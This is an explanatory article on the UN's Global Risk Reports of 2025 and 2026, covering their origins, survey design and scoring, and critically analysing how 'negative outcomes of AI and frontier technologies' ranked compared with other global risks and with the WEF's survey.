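# The UN Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report and its assessment of AI

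## Why the UN began a global risk report

The UN Global Risk Report is a United Nations publication on how government officials, risk experts, companies and civil society groups perceive 28 dangers to humanity, from pandemics and large-scale war to "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies". The first report came out in July 2025, although the United Nations (2024) dated it to the year of its survey, and the second report followed on 15 September 2026. Both use a perception survey, which records what respondents believe about risks rather than providing a technical estimate of them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) has a similar name but belongs to a separate annual series (the WEF report) with its own survey. The UN report comes from the Secretary-General's office and also covers how ready multilateral institutions are for each risk. Multilateral institutions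 are bodies through which many states act together, such as the UN and its agencies.

### From COVID-19 to *Our Common Agenda*

In September 2020 the UN's member states marked its 75th anniversary with a joint declaration, known as the UN75 declaration. One of its twelve commitments was to be prepared for future crises, in public health and beyond. COVID-19 had just caught governments unprepared. World output fell by an estimated 3.5 per cent that year and the pandemic pushed a further 124 million people into extreme poverty, according to the UN's *Our Common Agenda* (2021). That report was Secretary-General António Guterres's reply to the declaration, in which the states had asked for recommendations before the end of the General Assembly's 75th session, about a year later.

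Guterres presented Our Common Agenda on 10 September 2021. Five paragraphs of its fourth chapter deal with major risks, while most of the report covers other subjects, including social protection, schooling, outer space and the shortcomings of GDP. The passage on risks starts from global public goods, which benefit all of humanity and which no state can supply alone. Guterres wrote that when nobody provides them, the world gets global public "bads" in the form of serious risks. Some of these are existential, meaning that they threaten humanity's survival. He dated that possibility to the first nuclear weapons, and thought that advancing technology, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people had since widened it. He wanted better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but did not want to wait for agreement on them before acting.

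Guterres believed that preparation should not depend on guessing the type of crisis. The next one might be another pandemic, a new war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event or a fast-moving environmental disaster. It might also come from technological or scientific developments "gone awry and unconstrained by effective ethical and regulatory frameworks". AI fits that last description, though Guterres did not name it there. He raised AI regulation in a different section of the chapter, as a possible topic for the Global Digital Compact, a proposed agreement on shared principles for digital technology.

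Guterres therefore proposed that the UN submit a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report to Member States every five years". (The document's summary has the vaguer "on a regular basis".) The UN would draw on leading thinkers and data inside and outside its system to assess risk over the short, medium and long term. A planned Futures Lab and existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's annual early warning exercise would support this. Guterres did not mention a survey. He also wanted the report linked, "as appropriate", to the arrangements for governing each risk.

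The second proposal was an Emergency Platform for crises that foresight had not prevented. It would have no permanent staff or standing membership. Any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its type, would trigger it automatically, bringing together leaders from governments, UN bodies, financial institutions, companies, civil society and research. Its terms of reference would define in advance which crises qualify, who pays, and when the platform shuts down.

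### What needed the member states

Guterres sorted his proposals by who could carry them out. Half of the fifth chapter lists steps for the Secretariat, the staff he heads, and the wider UN system. The other half lists matters for member states, because only they can decide about the UN's main organs. A Secretary-General can set up units within his own staff, appoint advisers and publish reports, but he cannot remake an institution that the UN Charter created. For instance, Guterres wanted to turn the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ that has had nothing to do since 1994, into a forum that would act on behalf of future generations. The Millennium Project's *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022) pointed out that this would require a change to the Charter.

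The risk report was among the easier items because member states only had to receive it, not vote on its findings. Committees of the Secretary-General's senior officials gave final approval to the first report's list of risks. The Emergency Platform was harder because Guterres could only offer to work with governments on it. He put it on the programme of a Summit of the Future, a leaders' meeting he first planned for 2023. When the first risk report came out in 2025, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, co-chaired by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, was still asking for a mechanism like the platform.

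Guterres was free to publish but still depended on member states. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI), a Geneva non-profit that works on bringing future generations into UN policy, followed the process closely. In a July working plan, SI (2022) noted that the General Assembly had allowed Guterres to go ahead with *Our Common Agenda*, but that every proposal in it still needed money and political support from member states. No country had clearly stepped forward as a champion. Guterres complained in *Our Common Agenda* that member states paid the UN too late and too unpredictably for it to plan.

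### How often, and about what

Liv Tørres and Maaike de Langen, who work on peace and justice at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, doubted that a report every five years would be frequent enough to be of practical use. Their review, *Our Common Agenda: A Quick Scan* (2021), came out in the month of the launch. A Secretary-General's term is also five years, so the plan meant roughly one report per term. Tørres and de Langen added that if the UN had to build a dedicated staff for this kind of analysis, that would be progress whatever happened to the report.

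The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, reached a similar view after surveying people in its own field. Its study for Guterres's office ran from 9 May to 1 July 2022 and drew on 189 people from 54 countries. It used a Real-Time Delphi, an online questionnaire in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own. Nearly 40 per cent rated the reports very critical for improving global foresight, and over half gave the Futures Lab the top rating. The Millennium Project called for a report every one or two years, with online updates in between, because change was accelerating and readers would otherwise lose interest. It also wanted a chapter on what governments had done since the last edition, equal space for opportunities, and estimates of what prevention costs compared with recovery. About half of the panel had worked in foresight or related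 fields for 20 years or more, so their support for more foresight was to be expected and is weak evidence that governments would read the reports.

In practice the UN moved towards the critics' position. In the first report it promised a second by December 2026, to track changes in perception and report progress in reducing the risks, and it compared regular surveys to a barometer. A five-year gap would have missed changes such as the rise of large-scale war, which climbed 16 places in the second report's ranking by imminence, meaning how soon respondents expect a risk to do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) described this as the survey's biggest upward shift. Because opinion can swing with the news, the results of a perception survey become outdated quickly. The original interval was therefore too long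 for this kind of survey, though it might have suited a slow work of scholarship.

The dispute over the risk report's content was quieter. People who work on existential risk noticed *Our Common Agenda* immediately. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, a forum post of September 2021, identified the five-yearly risk report and the Emergency Platform as the agenda's instruments for major risks. SI then tried to shape what the risk report would cover. It counted 69 proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, judged 15 of them directly relevant to long-term governance, and chose seven of those that also looked tractable. The risk report was one of the seven, and SI gave it a "high" claim on SI's resources.

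SI hoped the UN's report would replace the WEF report and shape the understanding of global catastrophic risks, which could do severe damage worldwide, and of existential risks. Its more modest working goal was for the text to represent both kinds of risk accurately, including those from emerging technologies. SI gave two reasons for the effort. First, an official UN process that took existential risk seriously was a rare opportunity. Guterres's predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, had written a report on the needs of future generations in 2013, but member states had paid it little attention. Second, whatever the UN set up would last. A good process could serve future generations for decades, while a failed one might leave the vocabulary of existential risk diluted, politicised or stigmatised.

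SI planned to work with the official leading the report in Guterres's office, whom it regarded as like-minded on future generations, and to write a paper on catastrophic and existential risk with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council. It also meant to bring in specialists from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It intended its explicit proposals on advanced AI for other channels, chiefly the Global Digital Compact and a board of former leaders advising Guterres. SI took no position on frequency. A year later, its published advice was more about institutions for future generations than about the risk report. *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023) recommended a special envoy, a more ambitious Futures Lab and a declaration on future generations.

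It is hard to tell how much effect any of this had. The first UN report's acknowledgements thank SI among a dozen or so organisations and individuals who joined in consultations and reviews, including the World Bank, the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re, and the World Economic Forum (WEF). This shows that SI took part, but not whether it influenced the report. The outcome only partly matches SI's hopes. The UN gave technology its own category, but it defined a global risk as an event or condition with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet", a threshold far below extinction, and it made no separate class for existential risks. The WEF also continued to publish its own risk report.

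In January 2024 the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, proposed a third approach to the report's content, a "gap report" on global catastrophic risk. It would be modeled on the UN Environment Programme's annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares projected global emissions with the levels that climate goals allow. Such a report would presumably show how far existing protection falls short of what is needed, which would require an agreed measure of both. By then the Secretary-General's office was about to send out a questionnaire on perceptions of risk. It argued that perceptions shape priorities and determine which policies win support, though it acknowledged that technical assessments also matter.

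### Who made the first report and who paid

The Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit in the Executive Office of the Secretary-General was responsible for the work, under the Under-Secretary-General for Policy. Four partners gave core support: the UN Futures Lab, UNDRR, a Singapore institute for the public understanding of risk, and the University of Denver. The Futures Lab, by then established, built the four scenarios of the future that close the report. According to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025), the Singapore institute led the design of the survey method and carried out the analysis. According to the Pardee Institute's *UN Global Risk Report* page, the University of Denver's researchers defined more than 100 candidate risks, reviewed the literature on them and estimated how likely each was by 2050. They also supplied modelling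 for the scenarios. A "red team" of seven reviewers went over the methodology, the scenarios and the drafts.

The governments of Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore paid for the report. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI companies are based, contributed.

### Publication dates

The first report was published late, on 3 July 2025. On the survey form, the United Nations (2024) told respondents that their answers would inform a report "launched before the Summit of the Future in September 2024". The survey closed in May 2024, but the summit took place that September without the report. The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* gives the July publication date, and the International Environment Forum's notice of the release, *UN Global Risk Report 2024* (2025), was posted under the same date. The report's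 cover is dated 2024, so some later accounts, including Xinhua's, give that as the year of the first report.

The first report therefore came out more than a year after the last survey responses. Guterres conceded in the preface that "circumstances have shifted since the time of data collection". On AI in particular, the report reflects opinion from the spring of 2024.

The second report appeared on 15 September 2026, more than three months before the UN's own deadline. The UN put the number of survey respondents at 1,300, from 155 countries, compared with just over 1,100 from 136 countries in the first survey.

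## How the risks are chosen, surveyed and scored

The UN explained its method in the annexes to the first report. It had to decide which risks to list, whom to survey, which answers to keep and how to turn them into scores. Each decision affected AI's place in the results.

### The list of 28 risks

The UN drew more than 100 risks from over 40 well-known risk reports by public bodies, companies and civil society groups, and sorted them into five categories: societal, technological, economic, environmental and political. The University of Denver's Pardee Institute then assessed each risk's likelihood and impact. A risk made the shortlist if it had a non-negligible chance of occurring and would do significant harm to both people and ecosystems. More than 20 technical staff from across the UN reviewed the shortlist, and the UN settled on 28 risks after consultations between December 2023 and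 February 2024.

Because the UN drew on so many reports, it was unlikely to miss a widely discussed danger or to include one that few reports covered. It told respondents that the list was "not intended to be comprehensive" and let them propose additions at the end of the questionnaire, but the first report contains none of their proposals.

The ranking also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. Seven of the 28 risks are political and only four are technological: AI and frontier tech, cybersecurity breakdown, technology-driven power concentration and geoengineering disasters. "New pandemic" is listed separately from "biorisks", which covers disease outbreaks of any origin, so a respondent worried about another COVID-19 could express that worry twice. AI overlaps with other risks because its definition mentions misinformation and inequality, which are also listed as separate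 risks. Someone who fears AI mainly as a source of false information might rate misinformation high and AI lower.

Risk labels can also mislead. Respondents rated the "erosion of state authority", which means that a government can no longer keep order or provide basic services. The first report calls this risk "state sovereignty erosion", which sounds more like foreign interference.

In its first report, the UN did not print the Denver researchers' estimates of how likely each risk was by 2050, so readers cannot see where survey respondents were more or less worried than the researchers.

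### Who answered

The survey ran online from February to May 2024 and targeted five groups:

- officials of the 193 member states
- civil society organisations with consultative status at the UN
- companies that the UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, recognises
- risk experts and academics
- UN staff

The UN invited the respondents and asked them not to share the survey link. Most of them deal with risk or the UN in their work, which reasonably qualifies them to judge multilateral institutions. However, the survey cannot be used to measure public opinion, or even business opinion outside the UN's network. The UN did not publish how many people it invited, so the response rate is unknown.

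The UN kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses it received. It removed 144 because the respondent had not consented, 511 because the respondent had completed less than 53 per cent of the questions after the personal details, 6 because they duplicated another reply from the same member state, and 14 because it could not assign them clearly to a group. It kept unfinished responses that reached the 53 per cent mark. This preserved information, but the number of answers varied by question, and the UN did not report those numbers. Dropping the less complete responses may have favoured people with the patience for a 25-minute form or with strong views on global risk.

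Member states supplied 83 of the remaining responses, one per country, so more than half of the UN's members are not represented. Risk experts (436) and civil society (387) made up 74 per cent of the sample. The private sector contributed 106 responses and UN staff 86, and 13 respondents did not fit a single group. The first report states that all the groups agreed on the most pressing risks, but gives no separate ranking for any of them. Readers therefore cannot check whether governments, who would have to negotiate any agreement on AI, viewed the risks of AI differently from the experts.

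Respondents were also unevenly spread across regions. Europe and North America, with about a seventh of the world's population, supplied 46.3 per cent of them. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied 19.7 per cent, and Central and Southern Asia, with about a quarter of the world's population, supplied 7.1 per cent. Only 27 respondents were from Oceania, but the first report still gives a top ten for that region, as it does for the others.

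The UN described no weighting by region or stakeholder group, so each respondent apparently counted the same in the global scores. AI would probably have ranked higher if every region had counted equally. The two regions that had it in their top ten in 2024 (Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia) supplied only 161 respondents between them.

### What they had to rate

Every respondent assessed the imminence, likelihood and severity of all 28 risks. For imminence, they chose whether each risk was already doing significant harm or would do so in 1 to 7 years, in 8 to 15, in 16 to 25, or after 2050. They rated how likely each risk was to do harm by 2050, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"), and how severe the impact would be if it did occur by then, from 1 ("no impact at all") to 7 ("extremely severe"). They could answer "don't know" to any of these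 questions.

A seven-point scale is quick to use, and respondents don't have to invent a probability for something like a collapse in the rule of law. But two people who both choose 6 may have quite different probabilities in mind. The severity scale also has a maximum of 7, which a respondent who thinks a risk could kill a tenth of humanity and one who thinks it could kill everyone would presumably both choose. The survey therefore cannot distinguish extinction, including extinction through AI, from a catastrophe that most people would survive.

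Respondents also ranked the five risks they thought multilateral institutions should treat as most urgent. A risk earned 5 points for each first-place ranking and 1 point for each fifth-place ranking. This was the survey's most direct question about priorities, but the first report contains no ranking based on it.

For the rest of the questionnaire, the software assigned each person five risks at random. Respondents named other risks that might cause, worsen or follow from each of the five. They rated how able multilateral institutions were to identify each risk in advance, reduce its likelihood and mitigate the damage, then chose the best forms of action and the main obstacles. Asking everyone about all 28 risks in this detail would have made the survey far too long, but assigning only five left a much smaller sample for each risk.

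The UN did not require respondents to have specialised knowledge of any risk. It asked about their fields of expertise and whether they worked with multilateral institutions, so it could have compared the preparedness ratings of those who did with the ratings of those who did not. The first report does not include this comparison.

### From ratings to scores

Importance is likelihood multiplied by severity, according to the UN's Risk Explorer, an online tool for viewing the results. Scores can therefore range from 1 to 49. AI and frontier tech ranked 17th in 2024 with 31.0, about what a risk would get if respondents gave it 5.6 for both likelihood and severity. Inaction on climate change ranked first with 37.2, and space-based events, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, ranked last with 23.4.

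The UN did not specify whether it multiplied each respondent's two ratings and then averaged the products, or multiplied the two average ratings. The two methods can give different scores. If one respondent gives two 7s and another gives two 3s, the first method produces 29 and the second produces 25.

Probability and harm are usually combined by multiplying them, but this works properly only when the numbers measure real quantities. A likelihood of 7 with a severity of 3 scores 21, and so does a likelihood of 3 with a severity of 7, although the second might be a catastrophe and the first a nuisance. A risk with a likelihood of 2 can't score above 14, however severe it would be. Conditions that already exist tend to score higher because respondents can hardly call them unlikely. About 84 per cent of respondents thought misinformation and disinformation were already doing widespread harm,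 and this risk ranked third for importance.

The scores in the middle of the table are close. One more point would have put AI level with the risk in 13th place, and one point less would have dropped it to 21st. The UN published no margins of error. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a random sample of 1,111 people would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, enough to move AI between roughly 15th and 19th. The 0.6-point margin is only illustrative, and it would not account for any bias in who was invited to take part.

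For imminence, the UN calculated the share of respondents who chose each period, as well as an average. It left out the "don't know" answers and didn't report how many there were. For AI, the number of people unwilling to guess would have been informative.

Preparedness is the average of the three ratings of multilateral institutions. AI and frontier tech received 4.2 for identification, 4.0 for reduction and 4.1 for mitigation, which average 4.1. The average across all risks was 4.3, and scores ranged only from 3.6 to 4.8. The preparedness ranking is much less certain than the importance ranking. Each person rated five of the 28 risks, so each risk received at most about 198 ratings on average (1,111 × 5 ÷ 28), and fewer if some people skipped the question or answered "don't know". With a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points, so AI's true place could be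 anywhere from second-least prepared to about the middle of the list.

The UN then plotted importance against lack of preparedness and shaded the corner where both were high. The 11 risks in that corner became the Global Vulnerabilities, AI and frontier tech among them. The UN stated no cut-off for either score, and the results are hard to reconcile with any simple one:

| Risk | Importance | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability |
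|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier tech | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |

The UN classes power concentration as a Global Vulnerability but not non-state actors, such as terrorist and criminal groups, even though respondents ranked non-state actors one place higher for importance and thought institutions were less prepared for them. No rule that consistently favours higher importance and lower preparedness could produce that result. The UN may have judged by eye which risks formed a group on the chart, since it describes the vulnerabilities as clusters that each belong to one category. Respondents rated AI at least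 as important as power concentration and thought institutions were no better prepared for it, so including both is consistent. But AI is near the edge of the group, and a slightly stricter line would have excluded both.

### Do perceptions measure danger or attention?

The UN defends its use of perceptions by saying that they shape priorities and support for policies. This is partly convincing, because a technically excellent estimate of a risk achieves little if nobody with power believes it.

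Survey respondents may worry about whatever has been in the news, and the second survey gives this objection some support. The perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk between 2024 and 2026. The United Nations explained that "attention has shifted" since COVID-19, but did not claim that pandemics had become less likely. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, describes a similar warning in the second report about environmental risks that had fallen in the ranking. According to the report, these risks had become less visible but no less dangerous, and issues that attract less attention often lose funding.

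That last point weakens the UN's defence. If risks that get more attention rank higher, and higher-ranked risks get more money, neglected risks will become more neglected. The defence also fits the sample badly, because perceptions matter politically when decision-makers hold them, and only 83 of the 1,111 respondents in 2024 answered for governments. If the aim is to learn about the risks themselves, experts are a better choice, but then it would make sense to ask them about their own subjects.

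A rise in concern about AI between 2024 and 2026 could reflect publicity, real improvements in AI systems, or both, and the survey cannot separate them. Technical estimates of AI risk also depend heavily on judgement, because there is no long record of past disasters to count. The results are therefore good evidence of what this professional community worries about, but weak evidence of how dangerous each risk is. The second report states, "The rankings in this report measure perceptions of risk", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). In the foreword, however, Guterres called its contents "the evidence that must inform our choices".

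### How another design ranks AI

The World Economic Forum (WEF)'s *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, shows how much a ranking can depend on the question. The WEF surveyed its network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of 1,564 responses. It listed 33 risks, with AI separate from other frontier technologies such as quantum computing, biotechnology and geoengineering. Respondents rated the risks' severity from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The WEF averaged these ratings, weighting respondents equally, and did not multiply them by likelihood.

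AI's rank in the WEF survey depended on the question. It came 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Other frontier technologies came last over two years and 25th over ten. When the WEF asked for the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, AI came 8th.

AI could rank 8th on one question and 30th on the other because the two count opinions differently. Only 4 per cent of respondents, around 50 people, chose AI as the most likely crisis of 2026, but that put it 8th because the votes were spread over 33 risks. A small, very worried minority can raise a risk's rank in that kind of count while barely changing its average score. The World Economic Forum suggested that respondents saw AI's harms as fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's low place reflects how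 the list divides up harms as much as a lack of concern.

The UN survey combines AI and other frontier technologies into one item, although the two are 20 places apart in the WEF's ten-year ranking, so nobody can tell which of them a respondent had in mind when rating it. The UN's likelihood and severity questions also cover a single period ending in 2050, so the importance score cannot show whether respondents expect AI to do more harm later. The imminence question only partly fills this gap, because it covers when serious harm begins but not how bad it will become.

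The UN and WEF rankings are not directly comparable. Business supplied 38 per cent of the WEF's respondents but under 10 per cent of the UN's in 2024, while sub-Saharan Africa supplied 5.6 per cent of the WEF's and 19.7 per cent of the UN's. The two surveys also differ in their risk lists, dates and scoring, so a gap between their rankings of AI has no single explanation.

### The second UN survey

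The UN kept most of the first survey's design for the second, which ran from 19 February to 24 April 2026. According to Xinhua, a somewhat larger group of respondents again assessed 28 risks in five categories for likelihood, severity, timing and preparedness. The similar design allows the two surveys to be compared, but unless the same people replied both times, part of any change will come from differences in who answered.

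The survey also asked again about links between risks. Respondents identified 705 connections, according to allAfrica. Only 756 links from one risk to another are possible among 28 risks, so between them respondents linked nearly every risk to every other. The strength of a link, meaning how many people named it, is more informative than the total.

At least one answer option seems to have changed. In 2024 respondents could choose "currently occurring" or "in 1-7 years", whereas the 2026 results include the share who expected a risk within one year. Someone who thought a risk was close but not yet present would have chosen "in 1-7 years" in 2024 and might have chosen "within one year" in 2026. Some of the changes in the imminence ranking could therefore come from the wording. The importance ranking is safer to compare if the UN calculated it the same way both times.

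## How to read the AI results of 2024 and 2026

In both surveys, the AI results are ratings of a single item, "negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies", so their interpretation depends first on what that item covers.

### What the AI item covers

The first report defined the item as harm to societies and ecosystems, intended or not, that results from progress in AI and related technology. It gave "increasing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation issues" as examples and allowed for others. It did not mention loss of human control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Respondents who already feared this could count it, but the definition would not have prompted others to think of it.

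Guterres has since spoken of AI in stronger terms. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026, the day after the second report came out, he listed "three existential threats" for reporters: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. "Runaway" suggests loss of control, which the UN had not asked about by name in 2024. If the UN kept the same definition in 2026, neither survey can be used to confirm or contradict his claim.

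Besides misinformation and inequality, the AI item overlaps with cybersecurity breakdown and technology-driven power concentration. If criminals used an AI model to break into hospital networks, the harm would fit cybersecurity breakdown at least as well as AI, because the UN defined cybersecurity breakdown as widespread failure to protect digital systems from attack and misuse. If one company gained enormous influence through its AI models, that would be power concentration, which includes the power of private companies. Even the deadliest misuse of AI might belong under biorisks, which include deliberate outbreaks of disease, or under weapons of mass destruction, which include future weapons as destructive as the atomic bomb.

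Respondents could rate several of these risks highly, so the overlap did not necessarily lower AI's score. But the score does not cover everything they feared from AI.

### The 2024 results

AI ranked 17th of 28 risks for importance. Its score of 31.0 was slightly below the average of 31.5 and well below the 37.2 for climate inaction. No technological risk reached the top ten. Cybersecurity breakdown came 14th, power concentration 19th and geoengineering disasters 26th.

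AI did rank first on one question, about imminence, where 42 per cent of respondents chose "in 1-7 years" for AI, more than for any other risk. A new pandemic followed with 41 per cent, cybersecurity breakdown with 38, a global financial crisis with 36 and large-scale war with 34. The lead over pandemics means little, because with about 1,100 answers each share would have a margin of error of about three percentage points even if the sample were random.

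A bigger problem with treating this list as a ranking of dangers is that each respondent could choose only one period per risk. Because 84 per cent thought misinformation was already doing widespread harm, at most 16 per cent could place it in any later period. The same limit applied to rising inequality, geopolitical tensions, climate inaction and large-scale pollution. Pollution had the lowest "currently occurring" share of the five, 64 per cent, which left at most 36 per cent for the next seven years. None of the five could have overtaken AI in that period, however worried people were about them. AI led because many respondents thought its worst effects were close but had not yet arrived.

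A UN chart headed "Risks most likely to occur, by timeframe" places AI in 2025 to 2031. The chart uses answers to the question about timing, which was separate from the one about likelihood, so the heading could mislead readers into thinking AI was the most likely danger of those years. A fairer comparison would add the people who thought a risk was already doing harm to those who expected it within seven years. For misinformation, that total is at least 84 per cent. The first report does not give the figure for AI.

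AI's preparedness score of 4.1 was a little below the average of 4.3, and almost all of the gap comes from identification. AI's identification score was 4.2, against an average of 4.7, and only space-based events, cybersecurity breakdown and geoengineering disasters scored lower. AI was 0.1 below average for reducing the likelihood of harm and average for limiting the damage. Respondents apparently expected institutions to notice AI's harms late but to handle them about as well as other harms.

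The UN linked the low identification scores for AI and several other risks to underdeveloped international frameworks. That explanation is incomplete, because underdeveloped frameworks should also make a risk harder to reduce, yet AI's score for reduction was close to average.

The UN grouped AI with cybersecurity breakdown and power concentration in a technological cluster within the 11 Global Vulnerabilities, and wrote there that institutions "struggle to catch up with rapid advances". It gave a breakdown of the barriers to action only for the ten most important risks, so it did not show what respondents thought was preventing better management of AI. It also did not mention AI when it described which forms of joint action respondents preferred for particular risks.

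AI made the top ten in only two of the seven regions. The first report's text makes this less clear by grouping AI with cybersecurity breakdown as top-ten concerns in "North Africa and Asia". In the accompanying chart, Central and Southern Asia has cybersecurity breakdown in its top ten but not AI.

Whether AI was "a top global risk" in 2024 depends on the measure. It was top for harm expected to begin within one to seven years, and it was on the UN's list of vulnerabilities. But 16 risks ranked higher for importance, which is what most readers would take "top" to mean.

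### AI in the four scenarios

The first report ends with four scenarios from the Futures Lab that run to 2050. Each combines a different crisis with a different level of international cooperation. The UN presented them as ways to think about choices, not as predictions.

In the "Breakdown" scenario, cooperation falls apart, governments abandon their climate commitments and major ice shelves collapse. Countries and companies that can track environmental changes with satellites and AI protect their own people, then use their advantage for economic, political and security gains. In "Status Quo", a disinformation campaign uses convincing videos of a country preparing for war against an ally. The UN did not specify whether the videos were made with AI. Many countries wall off their networks from one another, and governments rush to invest in frontier technologies and data centres, which increases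 pollution and reliance on fossil fuels.

The other two scenarios are more hopeful. In "Progress", governments respond well to a new pandemic. Their joint work improves data sharing and AI and prepares the ground for international governance of frontier technologies, although regulation still lags. In "Breakthrough", a cybersecurity breakdown cuts billions of people off from digital services, and governments and companies fix it within hours. They then cooperate on AI, quantum computing and advanced energy, which end up "safely integrated across sectors and regions".

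AI is a source of advantage in the first of these stories and an area for cooperation in the last two, but it never sets off the crisis. One reason may be that the Futures Lab started from the ten risks that the UN listed as most interconnected, and AI was not among them. The Lab also chose one crisis from each group of vulnerabilities, and for technology it chose cybersecurity.

The scenarios therefore reveal little about how AI might cause a disaster or how governments might stop one. In "Breakthrough", AI becomes safe because countries cooperate, but the UN did not describe what had made it unsafe or what those countries did about it. The scenarios also differ in both the crisis and the level of cooperation, so readers cannot tell how much difference cooperation makes. A cybersecurity breakdown in the fragmented world of "Breakdown" would have been a useful comparison.

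### What changed in 2026

In the second report's key findings, the United Nations stated that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, "including the risk of power concentration, rose sharply". Neither the published key findings nor the accounts by Xinhua and allAfrica include AI's importance rank, its score or its imminence. Dashes in the table mark figures missing from all three sources.

| Measure for AI and frontier tech | 2024 | 2026 |
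|---|---|---|
| Importance rank | 17th of 28 | — |
| Importance score | 31.0 | — |
| Share expecting serious harm in 1 to 7 years | 42% | — |
| Preparedness rank (1st is best prepared) | 21st of 28 | 24th of 28 |
| Regional top tens | Eastern and South-Eastern Asia; North Africa and Western Asia | Europe and North America added; full list — |
| Global Vulnerability | Yes | — |

According to allAfrica, "AI-related risks" entered the top ten in Europe and North America. The phrase could refer to the AI item, to power concentration or to both. Neither was in that region's top ten in 2024. Worries about AI, a financial crisis and the power of technology companies also grew in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where AI was already in the top ten.

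The result for Europe and North America matters most for the global ranking because that region supplied 46 per cent of the 2024 sample. If its share was similar in 2026 and the AI item was among the new entries, AI probably now ranks above 17th for importance. A modest change in ratings could move it up several places. On the 2024 scores, AI needed 32.6 to tie with large-scale war in tenth place. It would have reached that score if its average ratings for likelihood and severity had each been about 0.14 higher on the seven-point scale, say 5.71 instead of 5.57.

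There is less sign of a change in when people expect AI to do harm. Xinhua lists the biggest upward shifts, apparently all in imminence. Large-scale war comes first, followed by global financial crisis and supply chain collapse, which each rose 12 places, and cybersecurity breakdown, which rose 7. AI is not on the list. The increase in concern may therefore come mainly from people rating AI's harms as more likely or more severe, rather than closer.

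Respondents in 2026 also thought the multilateral system was least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua reports that power concentration ranked 22nd for preparedness, AI 24th, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. In 2024, the four technological risks already had the lowest average preparedness score of any category, at about 4.05, followed by societal risks at 4.25. AI fell three places between the surveys, and power concentration rose one.

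### Can two samples show a trend?

The UN surveyed a different mix of people in 2026, so part of any change could be chance. If individual importance scores had a standard deviation of 10 points in both years, the average scores of random samples of 1,111 and 1,300 people could easily differ by up to 0.8 points by chance alone. A rise of half a point could therefore be chance. The 1.6-point rise that would have put AI level with tenth place in 2024 is twice the 0.8-point difference.

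The mix of respondents could also have changed. In 2024 the two regions with AI in their top ten supplied 14.5 per cent of the sample. If people there scored AI three points higher than everyone else, and their share of the sample doubled in 2026, AI's global score would rise by about 0.4 points without anybody changing their mind. That would be enough to lift AI one place in the 2024 ranking. So a shift in regional mix could explain a small rise but probably not a sharp one.

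It also could not explain AI's entry into the top ten within Europe and North America, so the regional result is better evidence of a trend than a global rank would be. The UN could still have reached different kinds of people within that region, for example more technology experts or fewer environmental groups. To rule this out, the UN would have to compare the same stakeholder groups in both years or survey the same individuals again.

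Ranks can also mislead because a risk can climb when others fall. Biorisks and new pandemics, which lost the most importance between the surveys, were 11th and 12th in 2024. If both dropped below AI, AI would gain two places with no change in its own score. The UN's statement that concern about AI "rose sharply" suggests that its score rose too, but only the scores can show by how much.

The fall in AI's preparedness rank is much weaker evidence. If the UN again assigned each respondent only five risks, each survey had roughly 200 preparedness ratings for AI, and a difference of almost 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. In 2024, a score 0.1 points lower would have tied AI with the risks in 24th and 25th place. Respondents may well have lost some confidence in how institutions handle AI, but a fall of three places is too small to show that they did.

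### How war became the "biggest" risk

Press coverage of the second report shows how easily people confuse the measures. Xinhua's English story said that large-scale war had climbed 16 places "in imminence". Xinhua's Chinese story, 尚's *联合国报告：大规模战争在全球风险排名中迅速攀升* (2026), described the same 16 places as a rise in the ranking of global risks, without naming the measure. 蕃新聞's *聯合國報告：大規模戰爭躍升全球最大風險* (2026), on a Taiwanese news portal, called war the world's biggest risk in its headline, although the article linked the 16-place rise to imminence. The UN's own news service, in the article that allAfrica reprinted, used a headline about the world fearing major war more than any other risk, but the same article states that climate inaction is still the risk rated most important.

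The 2024 ranking is enough to expose the mistake. War was already tenth for importance, so it could have climbed nine places at most.

The headlines had some basis. War was the only risk in the top six on all four measures (importance, imminence, links to other risks and lack of preparedness). That makes it a strong candidate for the most worrying risk overall, but the UN did not combine the four measures into one ranking.

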